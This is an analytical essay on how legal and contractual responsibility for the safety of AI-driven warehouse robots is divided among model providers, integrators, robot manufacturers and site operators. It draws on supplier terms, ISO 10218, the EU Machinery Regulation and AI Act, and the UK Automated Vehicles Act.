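Intrinsic sells software for building and running robot applications, typically to an integrator. The integrator's own customer, such as a warehouse, is the "end customer". Intrinsic's *Robot Operating Terms of Service* come closer to a working division of safety duties than Google's or NVIDIA's documents do.

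The customer must keep written procedures for preventing harm. It must look for foreseeable risks, test its application on the actual equipment, respond to malfunctions and revise the procedures when the site or software changes. It must also train its staff and make sure that people near the robot know how it operates and what the risks are, so the worker behind the stack should at least have received a warning.

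Intrinsic keeps the important task of notifying customers about updates. Customers must install critical updates, including those that address a risk of injury, within 15 days. If a customer misses the deadline, Intrinsic may suspend the customer's access or install the update itself. The robot must also connect to Intrinsic's platform at least once a month, partly so that Intrinsic can check that the software is current. One company can therefore correct a fault at many sites, as the cloud providers did when they later changed their default settings.

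The integrator has to reassess its procedures after a change, and 15 days may be too short to retest a robot at dozens of sites, but leaving a known danger in place for longer could be worse. A contract can set the deadline, but someone still has to judge whether rushed retesting or a longer delay is the greater risk.

The remaining clauses protect Intrinsic from the companies further down the chain. Before a warehouse uses the software, the integrator must sign a contract with the warehouse that protects Intrinsic at least as well as Intrinsic's own terms do. The contract can't give the warehouse any right to enforce directly against Intrinsic. The warehouse must agree that the integrator alone is responsible for claims by the warehouse or any third party relating to the equipment or the application. Like Google, Intrinsic rules out some uses, including nuclear plants, air traffic control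 and any other environment with "heightened risks" of death or injury.

Universal Robots makes robot arms and the AI Accelerator, a kit for running AI models with them. The company's *Validity and Responsibility* requires whoever integrates the kit to assess the risks of the complete robot system, add any safeguards the assessment shows are needed, choose the safety settings, validate the installation, write the instructions and keep the records. This follows the practice for fenced robots, but an integrator using a general model can no longer examine every movement in advance.

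### Who pays under the licence

These documents mostly divide the work of preventing harm, while indemnities and limits on liability divide the cost of harm that occurs. The N1.7 card refers to NVIDIA's Open Model License, in which NVIDIA (2025) supplies the model "as is", without any warranty, and accepts no liability to the user for damages except where the law requires it. The user must also indemnify NVIDIA against third-party claims arising from using or distributing the model or its outputs.

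In the earlier example, the provider covered up to $40,000 of the integrator's losses. Under NVIDIA's terms, the provider would cover nothing, so an integrator that owed $300,000 and received $200,000 from its insurer would bear $100,000 itself instead of $60,000. If the worker sued the provider and won the same $300,000, the wording of the indemnity would let the provider claim that money from the integrator. It could do so even if the fault lay in the training, though some courts require clearer language before making one company pay for another's negligence.

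A cap on liability would leave the provider with part of the loss. A $1 million cap would give it a strong reason to look for the fault, while a cap equal to a year's fees would give it a weaker one. NVIDIA's licence goes further and excludes all liability to the user. The company charges nothing for the licence, though, so it has no fee from which to set money aside for claims.

One term in the licence does protect people near the robot. A user who disables a guardrail in the model without replacing it with a similar one loses the right to use the model. NVIDIA (2026) left this term out of a newer agreement, dated 9 March, but kept the exclusion of liability and the indemnity. The newer agreement governs the model in NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026), a version of N1.7 that the company trained further so that a Unitree G1 humanoid could pick up an apple and put it down.

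### When every supplier excludes the same work

Suppose the integrator uses Gemini Robotics ER 2 to plan and GR00T N1.6 to move a Universal Robots arm, and runs its application on Intrinsic's software. The combination is invented, but each product's document would apply to a company that chose it. The arm is heavy and will work in aisles where people kneel, bend and walk past.

Google bars use where safety protocols are vital and an injury is foreseeable, which seems to describe a warehouse aisle. NVIDIA never intended N1.6 for applications that need functional safety, and a mobile arm among people needs at least a reliable way to stop. Intrinsic's exclusion of "heightened risks" may or may not cover the aisle, depending on what the aisle is compared with. Universal Robots doesn't exclude work near people, but it leaves the whole risk assessment to the integrator.

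If the integrator reads the terms strictly, it can't build the robot. If it builds the robot anyway, Google could accuse it of breaking the terms, and each model provider could argue after the accident that the warehouse lay outside the intended use. The intended use is what a supplier says its product is for, and it limits many of the supplier's duties. Moving parcels among people is ordinary work for a mobile robot, but it could fall outside the intended use of every model inside it.

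Read literally, Google's clause is even wider, because it mentions property damage as well as injury, and a robot that handles other people's parcels can foreseeably drop one. Read this way, the clause would forbid even the work of a robot alone in a locked room if safety protocols were vital there.

A narrower reading is possible. Google names healthcare and transportation as its examples, and it is unlikely to mean a ban on all commercial settings, since it asks for discretion in them. NVIDIA's exclusion can be read as a sensible engineering warning not to rely on the model to stop the arm. An integrator can comply by fitting a safety-rated controller, though this wouldn't help with a semantic hazard such as the falling stack.

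Large customers may also negotiate better terms than the published ones, which small integrators usually accept. Norhashim describes this "take it or leave it" problem and links it to the small number of developers, who may not differ much in how responsibly they work. An integrator can't price a risk by bargaining if every provider offers the same exclusion.

### What suppliers can and cannot see

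Suppliers can fairly answer much of this by saying that they can't see the site. NVIDIA doesn't know who has downloaded its weights, what gripper they have attached or how high the cartons are. Even when it trained a model for a single task on one kind of robot, as in the apple example, it used 402 demonstrations and still told developers to test further for their own use. Universal Robots sells an arm that might end up packing biscuits or polishing metal. A supplier that had to answer for every site would need to inspect them all or sell only to a few customers it trusted.

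Providers may also be more honest when they state these exclusions than when they say nothing. A provider that has not tested its model among people should say so, and the warning is useful to an integrator that reads it. Participants at the AI Singapore discussion compared developers with universities, which train graduates but aren't responsible for what those graduates later do. The comparison is slightly too favorable to developers, because someone harmed by a model can't sue it as they could sue a graduate.

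This reply is convincing about the site. The provider shouldn't have to know where the warehouse piles its cartons, and the integrator or the warehouse can find out by walking down the aisle. But the reply doesn't justify giving the provider so few duties for the model itself. How often the model misjudges what is holding up a stack is a fact about the model, and the provider can investigate it with a few hundred pictures of stacks, without visiting the site.

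CoSAI would assign that work to the provider. In the chatbot example, the provider is responsible for the model's vulnerability to attack and for documenting its weaknesses, even though it can't see the customer's database. By the same reasoning, a robot model's provider would be responsible for the model's tendency to make dangerous plans and would publish what it knew. The suppliers' documents fall short of that. Google DeepMind refers readers of the ER 2 card to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general model it built ER 2 on, for known limitations. It does publish further safety evaluations in a technical report.

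The best version of this position is considerably more demanding than current contracts. Those contracts divide duties by layer, but companies with more bargaining power than the integrator wrote them and left it most of the duties. A supporter can reasonably answer that this is a fault in these contracts rather than in the approach, but it is less clear what would persuade a provider to sign better ones.

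### The worker who signed nothing

The worker behind the stack is not a party to these contracts, so an exclusion between NVIDIA and an integrator doesn't by itself remove any claim she has against either. NVIDIA's licence reflects this by limiting the company's liability only towards the user. It covers claims from everyone else through the indemnity, which would be unnecessary if injured outsiders couldn't sue.

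How the companies divide the cost may still affect her. If the provider relies on a small integrator's promise to protect it, that promise is worth little once the integrator goes bankrupt. If she can prove a case only against the integrator, its bankruptcy could leave her with only its insurance and any cover her employer carries. Statutes also limit how far a company can exclude its liability, even to another company that has agreed to the exclusion.

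Contracts can do more for her before the accident. Intrinsic's terms require the integrator to inform people near the robot. That duty is for her benefit, even if only Intrinsic can enforce it. The warehouse could insist on similar promises about stack heights, test results and stopping distances. It has a reason to, since it employs her and will lose her work while her ankle heals.

### Aisle four under a better contract

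Applying the rule of one accountable company carefully means splitting some of the eight tasks so that a single company can answer for each part. The companies in the warehouse might agree on the following division.

| Safety task | Accountable company | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard assessment | Integrator | The provider's list of known weaknesses, and the warehouse's account of how staff use the aisles |
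| Testing the general model | Provider | Reports of bad plans from integrators |
| Testing the fine-tuned model on cartons | Integrator | Photographs of real stacks from the warehouse |
| Building the safety-rated controller | Manufacturer | The loads and speeds the integrator expects |
| Setting its limits | Integrator | The manufacturer's stopping distances |
| Site layout | Warehouse | A maximum stack height from the integrator |
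| Training | Warehouse | Instructions from the integrator, including requests to avoid |
| Updates | Integrator | Notice from the provider, and use of the old model until tests of the new one are complete |
| Monitoring | Integrator | Near-miss reports from the warehouse, and access to any records the provider holds |
| Reporting an incident to the integrator | Warehouse | A named contact at the integrator |
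| Passing the report to the provider and manufacturer | Integrator | A promise from each to investigate |

This contract would have had a reasonable chance of preventing the accident. With photographs of real stacks, the integrator might have noticed that the model reached for the nearest carton regardless of what was resting on it. The height limit would have made a falling stack less dangerous. A report of a near miss the week before would have reached someone who could change the software. After an accident, investigators could check each row to see which company had failed to do what it promised.

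The list also shows how much depends on the right-hand column. The integrator can't demand a list of weaknesses from a provider whose standard terms don't offer one, and it can use the old model for longer only if the provider keeps it running. Downloadable weights would let the integrator keep using the old model but wouldn't give it the list of weaknesses.

The companies would also need a rule for hazards that nobody listed. Lawyers usually write a clause assigning these to one party, and the integrator is the obvious candidate. It would then be responsible for dangers that neither it nor the provider had thought of, in addition to six of the eleven rows. An integrator with 20 employees might sign such a clause to win the lease, but it would have no sound way to price it.

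## The case for one company answering for the finished robot

Even the better contract would leave the integrator with most of the jobs, and probably with every hazard that nobody had listed. For that reason, supporters of a single answerable company would have it assess the finished robot where it will work, decide whether it is safe enough to use and sign a statement saying so. That company could buy parts, advice and test results from anyone, but it could not satisfy a regulator by pointing to a supplier's terms.

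### Harm from the combination

Nothing broke in aisle four. The worker was injured because the robot pulled the nearest carton from a tall stack while the worker was kneeling behind it. Pulling out the carton would have been harmless if it had stood alone. Each supplier could have tested its own part thoroughly and found no fault.

The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of parts. The model, the cameras, the gripper, the robot's body and the site are five things to check, but they form ten pairs that could interact badly, as well as larger groups. Dividing duties by layer makes a company responsible for each of the five, but no company is responsible for a pair unless the companies thought of it when they wrote the contract. A company that answers for the whole robot is responsible for all ten pairs, including those it overlooked.

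A required signature also gives someone the authority to keep a robot out of service. In a chain of suppliers, every company can deliver a part that meets its specification, and an unsafe robot can still enter service because no company was responsible for stopping it. An integrator that has to sign has a reason to hold the robot back until the model provider's test results arrive. If a worker is injured, an inspector or the worker's lawyer can start with the company named on the robot instead of collecting every supplier's contract.

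The signing company would not have to do all the safety work or bear the whole cost of an injury. The warehouse operator would still keep its walkways clear, and the integrator could still seek compensation from a supplier whose part had failed.

### What the robot standards require

Robot safety standards have worked roughly this way for years. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot itself, which dates from 2006, and one on integration, which dates from 2011. ISO revised both in 2025. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US version, R15.06-2025, follows these two parts and adds a third for users.

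| Part | Main reader | What it would cover in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025, R15.06 Part 1 | Robot manufacturer | The arm and its built-in safety functions |
| ISO 10218-2:2025, R15.06 Part 2 | Integrator | The arm together with its gripper, its sensors, the cartons and the aisle |
| R15.06 Part 3, in the US only | Warehouse | Safe operation, risk assessment on site and protection of staff |

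The integrator's part covers the complete application, including whatever the manufacturer supplied, so having three parts for three roles does not divide responsibility by layer. The integrator can rely on the manufacturer's figures for the arm's stopping distance, but it still has to assess the arm, the gripper and the aisle together.

The integrator's part of the standard has grown the most. By ANSI's count, the 2025 revision expanded it from 72 pages to 223, while the manufacturer's part went from 50 to 95. Some of the growth comes from guidance on grippers and manual loading that used to be in separate documents.

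The 2025 texts also use the term "collaborative application" where people used to say "collaborative robot". Sellers had applied the older term to arms designed to work beside people, which suggested that safety depended on the arm alone. But an arm that can bump into someone harmlessly with a soft gripper can wound the same person if it is holding a blade. ANSI describes the robot as only one component of a larger interaction, so "collaborative" now describes how a company uses the robot.

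An integrator can make an application collaborative by letting a person guide the arm by hand, using sensors to slow or stop the robot as somebody approaches, or limiting power and force so that contact is harmless. ANSI adds that the integrator must consider the whole interaction, including the tool and the workpiece. The workpiece in aisle four is the carton, so a proper assessment would have to cover what happens when the arm pulls it out. The integrator might still miss the danger, but it could not say that another company was responsible for looking for it.

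The standards have limits for a robot like this one. ANSI's summary of the main changes lists cybersecurity, grippers, test methods and clearer rules for safety functions, but no method for assessing a general AI model. Because the warehouse robot drives around, it also falls under standards for mobile machines, such as R15.08 in the US.

### Voluntary standards and the EU's list

ISO 10218 and R15.06 are voluntary. An integrator can sell a robot in the US without following R15.06, though a customer can require it in a contract, and ANSI notes that regulators and auditors use it as a reference during inspections.

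In the EU, standards remain voluntary even after the European Commission lists them in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. But if a machine is built to a listed standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A company that doesn't follow the standard has to prove in some other way that its machine meets those requirements.

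The European Commission listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 under the old Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026). The same decision repeals the entire list from 20 January 2027, when the new Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive, so the listing gives a presumption of conformity for only about four and a half months.

The new Regulation needs its own list of standards. By April, officials had nearly finished comparing about 670 existing standards with the new requirements, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). They planned to attach restrictions where a standard falls short, for example on AI safety. According to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a trade body's summary of the same meeting, the first listings were expected in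 the third quarter of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published them by early December. If it lists ISO 10218 with a restriction on AI, an integrator could rely on the standard for the emergency stop but would have to show for itself that the model is safe.

The minutes of that meeting also record a French paper on the draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machinery risks. The draft would allow other safeguards where physical guards are impractical, which appears to conflict with the Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. The participants broadly agreed that the draft needed improvement and alignment. The outcome could decide how an integrator may protect people who share an aisle with an unfenced robot.

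### Who signs under the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It puts most duties on the "manufacturer", which can be a company other than the one that builds the robot's body. The term includes any company that makes a machine, or has one designed or made, and markets it under its own name or trademark, as well as any company that makes a machine for its own use. The integrator that leases out the finished warehouse robot under its own brand is therefore the legal manufacturer. If the warehouse had bought the parts and assembled the robot itself, the warehouse would be the manufacturer.

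The legal manufacturer must ensure that the machine meets the Regulation's essential health and safety requirements. It compiles a technical file, carries out the required assessment, signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Drawing up the declaration makes it responsible for the machine's compliance. If the manufacturer later has reason to believe that the machine does not comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall the machine, and tell the authorities at once if anyone is at risk.

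For machines outside a list of higher-risk categories, the manufacturer does the assessment itself. The signature shows who is answerable, but it doesn't guarantee that an independent expert has examined the robot.

An arm without a gripper or a task is normally "partly completed machinery", an assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself and is meant only for building into something else. The company that built the arm still has a defined set of duties, and the integrator takes over after that.

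| | Supplier of the arm | Integrator, as legal manufacturer of the finished robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Those relevant to the arm | All that apply to the finished robot |
| Declaration | Of incorporation | Of conformity, with the CE mark |
| Information to hand over | Assembly instructions | Instructions for use and safety information |
| Records | Technical file, kept at least ten years | Technical file, kept at least ten years |
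| If the product does not comply | Correct, withdraw or recall it | Correct, withdraw or recall it |

The law entitles an integrator to assembly instructions from the arm's supplier, however small a customer the integrator is. This fixes a problem with the contracts, since an integrator can only ask a model provider for a list of known weaknesses and has no legal right to one.

The Regulation places no similar duties on the supplier of a planning model. It treats separately sold software as a regulated product if the software is a safety component, which requires, among other things, that its maker designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function. A model that chooses which carton to move has no such function, and NVIDIA expressly disclaims safety-function use of GR00T N1.6 in its documents. The integrator therefore receives a declaration and instructions with the arm but has no right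 to either with the model, even though it answers for both the arm and the model.

Inspectors may face a similar difficulty. They can ask the legal manufacturer for source code or programming logic in the technical file if they need it to check compliance. But the Regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language that humans can understand, and model weights don't fit that description because they are a long list of numbers.

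Who signs for a humanoid, and so answers for it, could depend on how the company selling it describes it. A machine already counts as complete machinery if it lacks only the software for a specific application its manufacturer foresaw. A company that sells a humanoid for moving parcels, with the parcel software to follow, would therefore be the legal manufacturer from the start. But a company that sells an almost identical body for no particular task could argue that the body is only partly completed and that whoever gives it a task should sign.

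An EU law of July 2026 amended the Regulation and changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. Certifico's *Regulation on machinery* (2026) records changes to Articles 8, 20 and 47. The law did not change Article 3, which defines manufacturer, partly completed machinery and substantial modification.

### Four changes to the warehouse robot

A signature covers the robot as it was when the company signed. The Regulation deals with later changes through the idea of a substantial modification, which is a physical or digital change to a machine that is already on the market or in service. Article 3 sets three conditions, and the change must meet all of them:

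- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- Dealing with that hazard or risk requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures to ensure the machine's stability or mechanical strength.

Whoever makes such a change becomes the machine's legal manufacturer and must declare, on its "sole responsibility", that the machine complies. Private individuals who alter their own robots for their own use are exempt. CMS's *Physical AI*, a law firm's overview of the rules, points out that an integrator can also become a manufacturer under this provision if it alters a machine that another company has already completed.

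Suppose the integrator has signed for the warehouse robot and put it to work, and the warehouse then replaces the suction gripper with a clamp that can lift heavier cartons. If the integrator's instructions allowed for that clamp, the change was foreseen and the integrator remains the manufacturer. If they didn't, and the extra weight could tip the robot over unless someone adds ballast, the change meets all three conditions and the warehouse becomes the manufacturer. A clamp that only drops more cartons may increase the risk without requiring either kind of remedy. The clamp's supplier may also have duties, because a device that gives a machine a new function can be a regulated product unless it counts as a tool.

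Raising the speed limit is harder to classify. A robot that takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.45 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. From 2 metres per second it needs 1.4 metres, about three times as far. If the integrator planned for the higher speed, the legal position stays the same. If it didn't, and the robot now needs an additional scanner wired into its safety controls, the warehouse has made a substantial modification. But the warehouse might be able to widen the existing scanner's detection zone instead. On a literal reading, that would not count as a substantial modification, because it alters the safety control system without adding a protective device.

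Next, the warehouse fine-tunes the planning model on its own pictures to make it faster, and the robot starts taking cartons from the bottom of stacks. The definition includes digital changes, the integrator did not plan this one, and the hazard is new. The third condition is the obstacle, because the obvious remedies are retraining the model, barring the robot from touching cartons with others on top, or keeping the stacks low, and none of these is a guard or a protective device in the ordinary sense. The alternative about stability doesn't help, since it concerns the stability of the machine, and the accident in aisle four was a falling stack.

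The integrator's fine-tuning was part of making the robot because it happened before the robot entered service. The company that first trains the robot on cartons must therefore take responsibility for the result, while a company that retrains it a month later may not have to, even if the retraining is more dangerous.

A supporter of the Regulation could answer that the condition depends on what the risk requires, whatever remedy the warehouse prefers. If nobody can show that retraining has fixed the problem, the only adequate protection may be a sensor that stops the robot whenever a person is near a stack. Connecting that sensor to the safety controls would satisfy the definition. This reading is sensible, but it requires somebody to have already recognised the hazard.

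The last change is an update that the model provider pushes overnight. If the integrator's technical file provides for model updates, the change looks foreseen, and the integrator remains answerable for a model it may not have tried. The integrator could object that it foresaw updates in general but not this change in behaviour, and the definition doesn't specify how precisely a change must be foreseen. If the update was unforeseen and meets the other conditions, the provider appears to have carried it out. The provider would then become the legal manufacturer of a robot it has never seen, and perhaps of hundreds of others. Few providers would accept that willingly, so they have a reason to let integrators decide when to switch versions.

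The definition suits changes whose risks can be reduced with hardware. A change is therefore less likely to count as a substantial modification if it creates a danger that no guard can reduce than if a guard would fix the problem. If a change falls short of the definition, nobody has to sign for the robot as it now behaves, although the warehouse still owes its staff a safe workplace under other laws. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who are treated as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer that fine-tuned the robot before passing it on would probably have to sign for it, while a warehouse that did the same work afterwards might not.

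The Commission is drafting a guide to the Regulation, with a subgroup on AI, and the guide may clear up some of these cases. Officials confirmed in April that it will not be binding, so the courts would ultimately settle any doubt about the definition.

### A named company for each self-driving vehicle

Cars and lorries are mostly outside the Machinery Regulation because they have their own approval rules. In Great Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for the government to name the company answerable for a self-driving vehicle before it drives itself on the road. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company that answers for how the vehicle drives itself. The authorisation must also identify the features that let the vehicle pass the "self-driving test", which is broadly whether it can drive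 itself safely and legally.

Under the Act, a person sitting where they could take control of a vehicle is the "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is engaged and they are not controlling the vehicle. With some exceptions, they commit no offence through the way it drives during that time. A similar rule would protect the warehouse supervisor who typed an ordinary request and had no reason to expect a stack to fall.

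A driverless taxi has no such person, so the Act adds a licensing scheme for operators, described in Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act* (2026). One company then answers for the driving and another for running the service, unless the same firm does both. Britain's single-company model can therefore involve two companies, but Parliament and regulators set the boundary between their duties instead of leaving it to a contract.

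The self-driving entity must also be of good repute and good financial standing. The Machinery Regulation sets no such condition for a manufacturer, so a company with few assets can take legal responsibility for a robot.

The Act keeps these duties separate from compensation. According to CMS, insurers will pay civil claims from other road users under a 2018 law. The government can also order a self-driving entity or operator to provide redress if it has broken a requirement and road users suffered loss, damage or "annoyance" as a result.

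Most of this is still waiting to start. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* noted that many provisions were not in force while the government collected views on the detailed rules, up to 5 March 2026. The Act is taking effect in pieces:

- Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving equipment and its software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*.
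- Since 15 May 2026, most of the scheme of permits for automated passenger services has been in force. The section on civil penalties for breaking its rules was left out, as Digital Policy Alert records.
- From 7 January 2027, regulations will restrict the terms companies may use to market vehicles as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

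The government plans to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Until then, there will be no record of how a self-driving entity acts after a serious crash, or whether it can get what it needs from its software suppliers.

### Signing for a model you cannot inspect

The integrator of a warehouse robot may have 20 employees, while the robot's model may come from one of the world's largest technology companies. Critics of holding one company responsible object that the integrator's sign-off on the robot's safety would then mean very little. A carmaker also answers for brakes it buys from a supplier, but it can write the specification, test the brakes until they fail and switch suppliers. An integrator that accepts a model on standard terms has no such leverage over the provider.

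Testing the finished robot only partly makes up for this. An integrator that wants no more than one dangerous movement a year from a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day needs a rate of at most one in 3.65 million. If a robot makes *n* movements without a dangerous one, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. The integrator would therefore need about 11 million safe movements with no dangerous ones among them, which would take one robot three years. A provider whose model ran 1,000 such robots could collect that many in just over a day, if it received the records. Both estimates assume that the test conditions resemble real use and that the model stays the same throughout.

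Directed tests, such as showing the model photographs of stacks, can find problems sooner. But they work only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and the argument for making a single company answerable was that it would also be responsible for the dangers nobody had anticipated.

Defenders reply that nobody forces the integrator to sign. It can refuse a model without test results. If enough integrators refuse, a provider that wants to sell to them will have to supply the results. On this view, a small firm that cannot judge whether its robot is safe shouldn't put it among people, and a rule that keeps such robots out of warehouses is working as intended.

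The integrator can also limit the harm the model can cause. If nobody can be near the stack when the robot moves a carton, the integrator doesn't need to know why the model picked that carton. A gate at each end of the aisle, wired to the safety-rated controller, could stop the arm whenever someone walks in. The integrator could also replace the supervisor's free typing with a menu of 20 tested requests and cap the stacks at knee height. Each measure replaces a question about the model with something an engineer can check directly, such as the height of a stack or whether the gate stops the arm.

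Such a gate would probably have prevented the injury to the worker in aisle four. The warehouse would lose time, because its staff could no longer scan labels while the robot worked. It had leased a robot run by a general model partly to avoid such restrictions, and with enough of them an older robot might do the job as well for less money. These drawbacks are acceptable in a warehouse, where people can usually wait outside an aisle for a few minutes.

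Fencing is much less useful when a robot works directly with people. A robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them, so a gate cannot separate the two. The integrator's remaining option is to refuse a provider's model, but this works only if another provider offers better evidence, and the Machinery Regulation does not oblige any provider to show the integrator a test result.

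## The case for duties on model providers

An integrator that must certify that a robot is safe needs to know how the robot's planning model fails, but relies on the model provider to share this voluntarily. Supporters of separate duties on model providers would legally require them to test their models for foreseeable dangers, tell integrators what they find and correct faults after release, regardless of their terms of service. Integrators would still assess the finished robot, and warehouse operators and other deployers would still maintain the sites where robots work.

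### One flaw in thousands of robots

Suppose that once in every million movements, a planning model picks a carton that is holding up others. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day will do this about once every 100 days. An integrator with 20 such robots will have a case about every five days, usually with nobody nearby, and could easily blame untidy stacking. If 5,000 robots run on the model, there will be about 50 cases a day.

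An integrator that halves the error rate by fine-tuning its own version of the model prevents one case every ten days, and the other 4,980 robots still have the flaw. A provider that makes the same improvement to the underlying model prevents 25 cases a day. The provider also has the best chance of noticing the pattern, as long as integrators report what they see.

As in cloud computing, a model provider can spread a flaw as widely as a repair. If an overnight update introduces a flaw, all 5,000 robots in a fleet may have it by morning. This is a good reason to require providers to test updates before releasing them.

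### Who depends on whom

The legal and technical argument for looking beyond the company that uses an AI system predates current robots. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes AI products as the joint work of several companies linked by flows of data. Even a home thermostat may rely on a national weather service, which relies on thermometers that other people own.

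In such a chain, a large provider depends little on any one of its many customers, while a customer may be unable to run its product without the provider. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this imbalance gives the provider power over the contract terms, which is consistent with the one-sided contracts that robot integrators face.

Faults in a model also pass to the products built on it. If a facial recognition service works poorly for some groups of people, every application that uses it inherits the problem. The customer may notice only when something behaves oddly, and may then struggle to trace the cause. Testing each component separately doesn't fully solve this, because statistical guarantees for one component may not hold once a company combines it with others.

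This argument strongly supports including the provider, but only weakly supports holding it responsible for everything. Cobbe and colleagues find that typically no single company controls the whole chain, and warn that rules aimed at the wrong company can defeat their own purpose. The paper contains no concrete proposals, but it covers a useful precedent from data protection law. The EU's highest court has held that several companies can be responsible for one chain of data processing, including a company that never sees the personal data. Each is typically responsible only for the stages it influences. By analogy, the provider would be responsible for the plan that the robot followed in aisle four, and the warehouse for how high it stacked the cartons.

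Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, reach a similar view by considering how AI should be regulated. Like supporters of division by contract, they note that each company knows only part of the risk, and they add that the companies adapting the models are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers. They would bring developers within the scope of regulation and divide responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, with the regulated user still primarily responsible. Microsoft funded the research. A model provider would welcome the user's primary responsibility but would like the extension of regulation to developers less.

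### Liu's rule that responsibility follows control

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), Shaoshan Liu applies this reasoning to robots. Liu, who directs embodied AI at a research institute in Shenzhen, observes that older automation kept control near where the machines worked. With general models, a distant company can shape what a robot does, while the effects on safety and jobs appear at the site. Liu concludes that "responsibility must follow control" and that accountability can't rest only on the company using the robot.

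Liu describes what each layer controls but lists duties for the chain as a whole: disclosure, incident notification, making products work together, and review of companies that control several layers. The right-hand column below applies these duties to the warehouse.

| Layer | What it controls, in Liu's account | A duty that would follow in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's capability and behaviour | Disclose how often the model makes dangerous plans, and notify integrators of new faults |
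| Platform provider | Whether products work together, and how hard it is to switch | Let the integrator export its records and change models |
| Integrator | How the robot fits into the work | Disclose the robot's configuration, and pass incident reports to the provider |
| Deployer | Where the effects on workers appear | Report incidents, with the model version in use |

To attribute an accident, investigators would need a record that connects the model version, the integrator's settings and the outcome at the site. Liu points to partial precedents, such as the lists of components that some software suppliers already provide. With such a record, the integrator could show that the robot began pulling out lower cartons the day after an update. Liu wants each company to have obligations in proportion to the decisions it makes, rather than the same liability as every other company.

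The rule is harder to apply when two companies have shaped the same behaviour. The provider trained the planning model and the integrator fine-tuned it, so both had some control over the choice of carton, but Liu offers no way to measure how much. Physical safety is also only a small part of Liu's subject. He thinks the biggest risk is that governments will be too slow to notice and respond to the effects of embodied AI, including those on work and market power. His proposed warehouse pilot would record safety incidents, but the thresholds for triggering a review are based on robots' operating hours, workers' hours and market share. He acknowledges that there is still little data on robots running on general models, so his argument rests more on how the industry is organised than on accident records.

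### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the systems that companies build on them. These models can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. The duties on their providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and the amendments of July 2026 left the duties in place, according to the law firm Cooley.

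Article 53 requires the provider to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must be good enough for those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The integrator is therefore legally entitled to some of the information that Google and NVIDIA offer only on their own terms, and that the Machinery Regulation doesn't require from a model's supplier. But the provider could probably comply with a fairly general account of the model's limitations, and Article 53 doesn't require it to find out how the model handles stacks of cartons.

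Providers of the largest models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. These duties concern very large-scale harm, and the accompanying code of practice focuses on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. A single broken ankle would not qualify as a systemic risk, though a fault that toppled stacks in thousands of warehouses might.

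It is also unclear which robot models count as general-purpose. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. A model that writes plans in text probably fits that description. A vision-language-action model that outputs only movements may not, even though it handles more of the steps between an instruction and the robot's movement. The provider with more influence over the robot could then have fewer duties.

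### Article 25 and the duty to help an integrator

Article 25 extends duties along the supply chain of "high-risk" AI systems, the category with the Act's most detailed requirements. A company takes over the provider's legal duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* gives the article's current wording.

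The original provider must then help the new provider by handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing "known limitations and failure modes" and giving it targeted access for testing. Lawmakers added this list in July 2026, along with fines for companies that ignore it. The list includes several things that an integrator seeking the better contract for the warehouse would request.

However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Google already prohibits safety-critical uses of its robotics model, and that kind of prohibition might be enough. Providers could therefore avoid the duty by using the same exclusions that made it seem necessary.

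Another paragraph of Article 25 covers suppliers in general, including those that supply AI models, and has no such exception. The supplier and the company responsible for the high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the company needs to comply with the Act. The parties still have to negotiate the details. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but they will be voluntary, and a model provider that dislikes an integrator's requests can presumably refuse to supply that integrator.

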